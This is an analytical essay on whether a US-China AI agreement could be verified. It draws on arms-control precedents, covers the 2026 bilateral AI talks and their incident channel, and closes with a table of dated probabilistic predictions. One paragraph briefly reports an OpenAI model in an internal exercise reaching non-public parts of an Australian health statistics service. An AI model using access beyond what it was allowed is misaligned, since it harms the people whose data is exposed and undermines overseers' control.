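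For an agreement between only the United States and China, the figures support using inspectors from the two governments. Those 61 arrangements probably come from far fewer treaties, most of them between Washington and Moscow, so they are weaker evidence than 61 separate treaties would be. Daley's joint secretariat would be unusual for a bilateral agreement, and its staff would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

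### Copies and unequal positions

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch crews destroy a banned missile and know that it was gone. But a government that had trained a forbidden AI model could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Inspectors in South Africa at least knew that the missing uranium-235 had to be somewhere, while copying a model uses up no material that inspectors could later try to account for.

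Inspectors would therefore need to detect a violation before the training run finished. Daley points out that later detection would inform the other government of the violation without giving it any warning. He wants monitoring during the run, a quick procedure for resolving suspicions, and agreed penalties. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing data centres so well that model weights could not be taken out, which might let inspectors monitor a model after training too.

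The two countries' unequal positions may be a larger obstacle. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964, when it was behind, and accepted limits in 1972, after it had caught up. Miars and colleagues scored treaties on verification out of 100. START, New START and the INF Treaty scored highest, at 54 to 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow were equally able and motivated to demand strict checks from each other. For AI, they expect reporting rules and triggers for closer scrutiny, with little deep access to models or data.

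American officials do not accept parity in AI. In May 2026 Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to talk. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because that would help China catch up (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

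A duty to declare training runs would be easier for China to accept than the 1964 freeze was for the Soviet Union, because declaring runs would not stop China from catching up. The United States would have less reason to agree, since its declarations would show its rival how far ahead it was and what it was about to try. Daley acknowledges that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to give warning. If Washington thinks a few months' lead could become permanent, better inspection methods will not persuade it to agree.

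### Two decades or two years

Scientists spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, much of that time before governments had agreed on a ban. Daley takes this as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but he thinks AI negotiators will not have that long.

The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. If the doubling continued for two years, AI models would be handling tasks about 100 times as long. This suggests that governments would be negotiating about systems very different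 from the ones they would eventually have to monitor. Time horizons do not measure computation, however, so the trend does not show how quickly a particular threshold would go out of date.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that inspection rules for AI would need continuous revision. Such revisions can stall, as when members of the CFE Treaty agreed on new limits in 1999 but never brought them into force. An AI agreement would be safer if technical staff could adjust the threshold within agreed bounds without new ratification. Daley proposes short rounds of joint testing, which companies and independent scientists could start unofficially. AI may speed up verification research, but it would also help people who want to evade the checks.

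### The talks in 2026

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The first talks took place days earlier as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

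Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they also have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The published terms do not show whether the United States would have to tell China about a similar event. The two governments also use different names for the talks, because the White House prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

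Another round was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned before the meeting over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The scandal makes this a poor time to ask American chip and AI companies to admit Chinese inspectors.

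Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed a human should always be involved before any major military operation begins. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the agreement has no inspectors, and it would be very hard to verify because nobody watching a missile launch from outside can tell whether a person or a computer approved it.

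These steps could still lead to something stronger. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. He recommends setting up a limited AI verification system whose powers governments could expand quickly after a crisis, as they expanded IAEA safeguards after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The incident channel is much weaker than those early safeguards, because it gives nobody a right to check anything.

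No AI disaster has yet had the political effect that the Cuban Missile Crisis or the discoveries in Iraq had on nuclear controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-assisted terrorist attack, a near miss or clear experimental evidence of danger might. Political upheaval might also lead to an agreement. Trump's party lost heavily in the midterm elections of November 2026, as Reagan's did in 1986, the year before the INF Treaty. Under Vaynman's theory, this gives Beijing reason to be less sure of American policy, and perhaps more willing to risk a deal. But Republicans often lose midterms under a Republican president, and most of those losses did not lead to treaties.

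### Predictions that could turn out wrong

The probabilities below are rough judgements. The first prediction has a fixed deadline, while the others apply only if, by the end of 2030, the two countries reach the kind of agreement described.

| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, neither country will have admitted the other's inspectors, or a joint team, to a large AI data centre to verify an agreement | 90% | One such visit |
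| A first numerical limit or reporting threshold will apply to chips, data centres, power or computation | 80% | A threshold based on what models can do |
| If there are on-site inspections, hosts will have to admit inspectors only to listed sites | 80% | A compulsory right to visit unlisted sites |
| If there are on-site inspections, trial visits to working data centres will come first | 75% | Compulsory inspections without trials |
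| If there are on-site inspections, most inspectors will work for the two governments | 65% | A joint or international body that employs most of them |

An AI agreement that included a compulsory right to visit unlisted sites would be the strongest evidence against Coe and Vaynman's explanation, unless someone had found a way to protect the secrets there. If the two countries accepted inspectors while the United States still insisted on keeping its lead, parity would matter less than SALT suggests. An AI disaster would raise the chance of inspections before 2029, although the IAEA took almost six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol.

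Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could promise there to tell each other about training runs above a stated amount of computation, which would fit the prediction about thresholds. Without an agreed way to check, each government would still depend on its own intelligence agencies to find out whether the other was keeping the promise.
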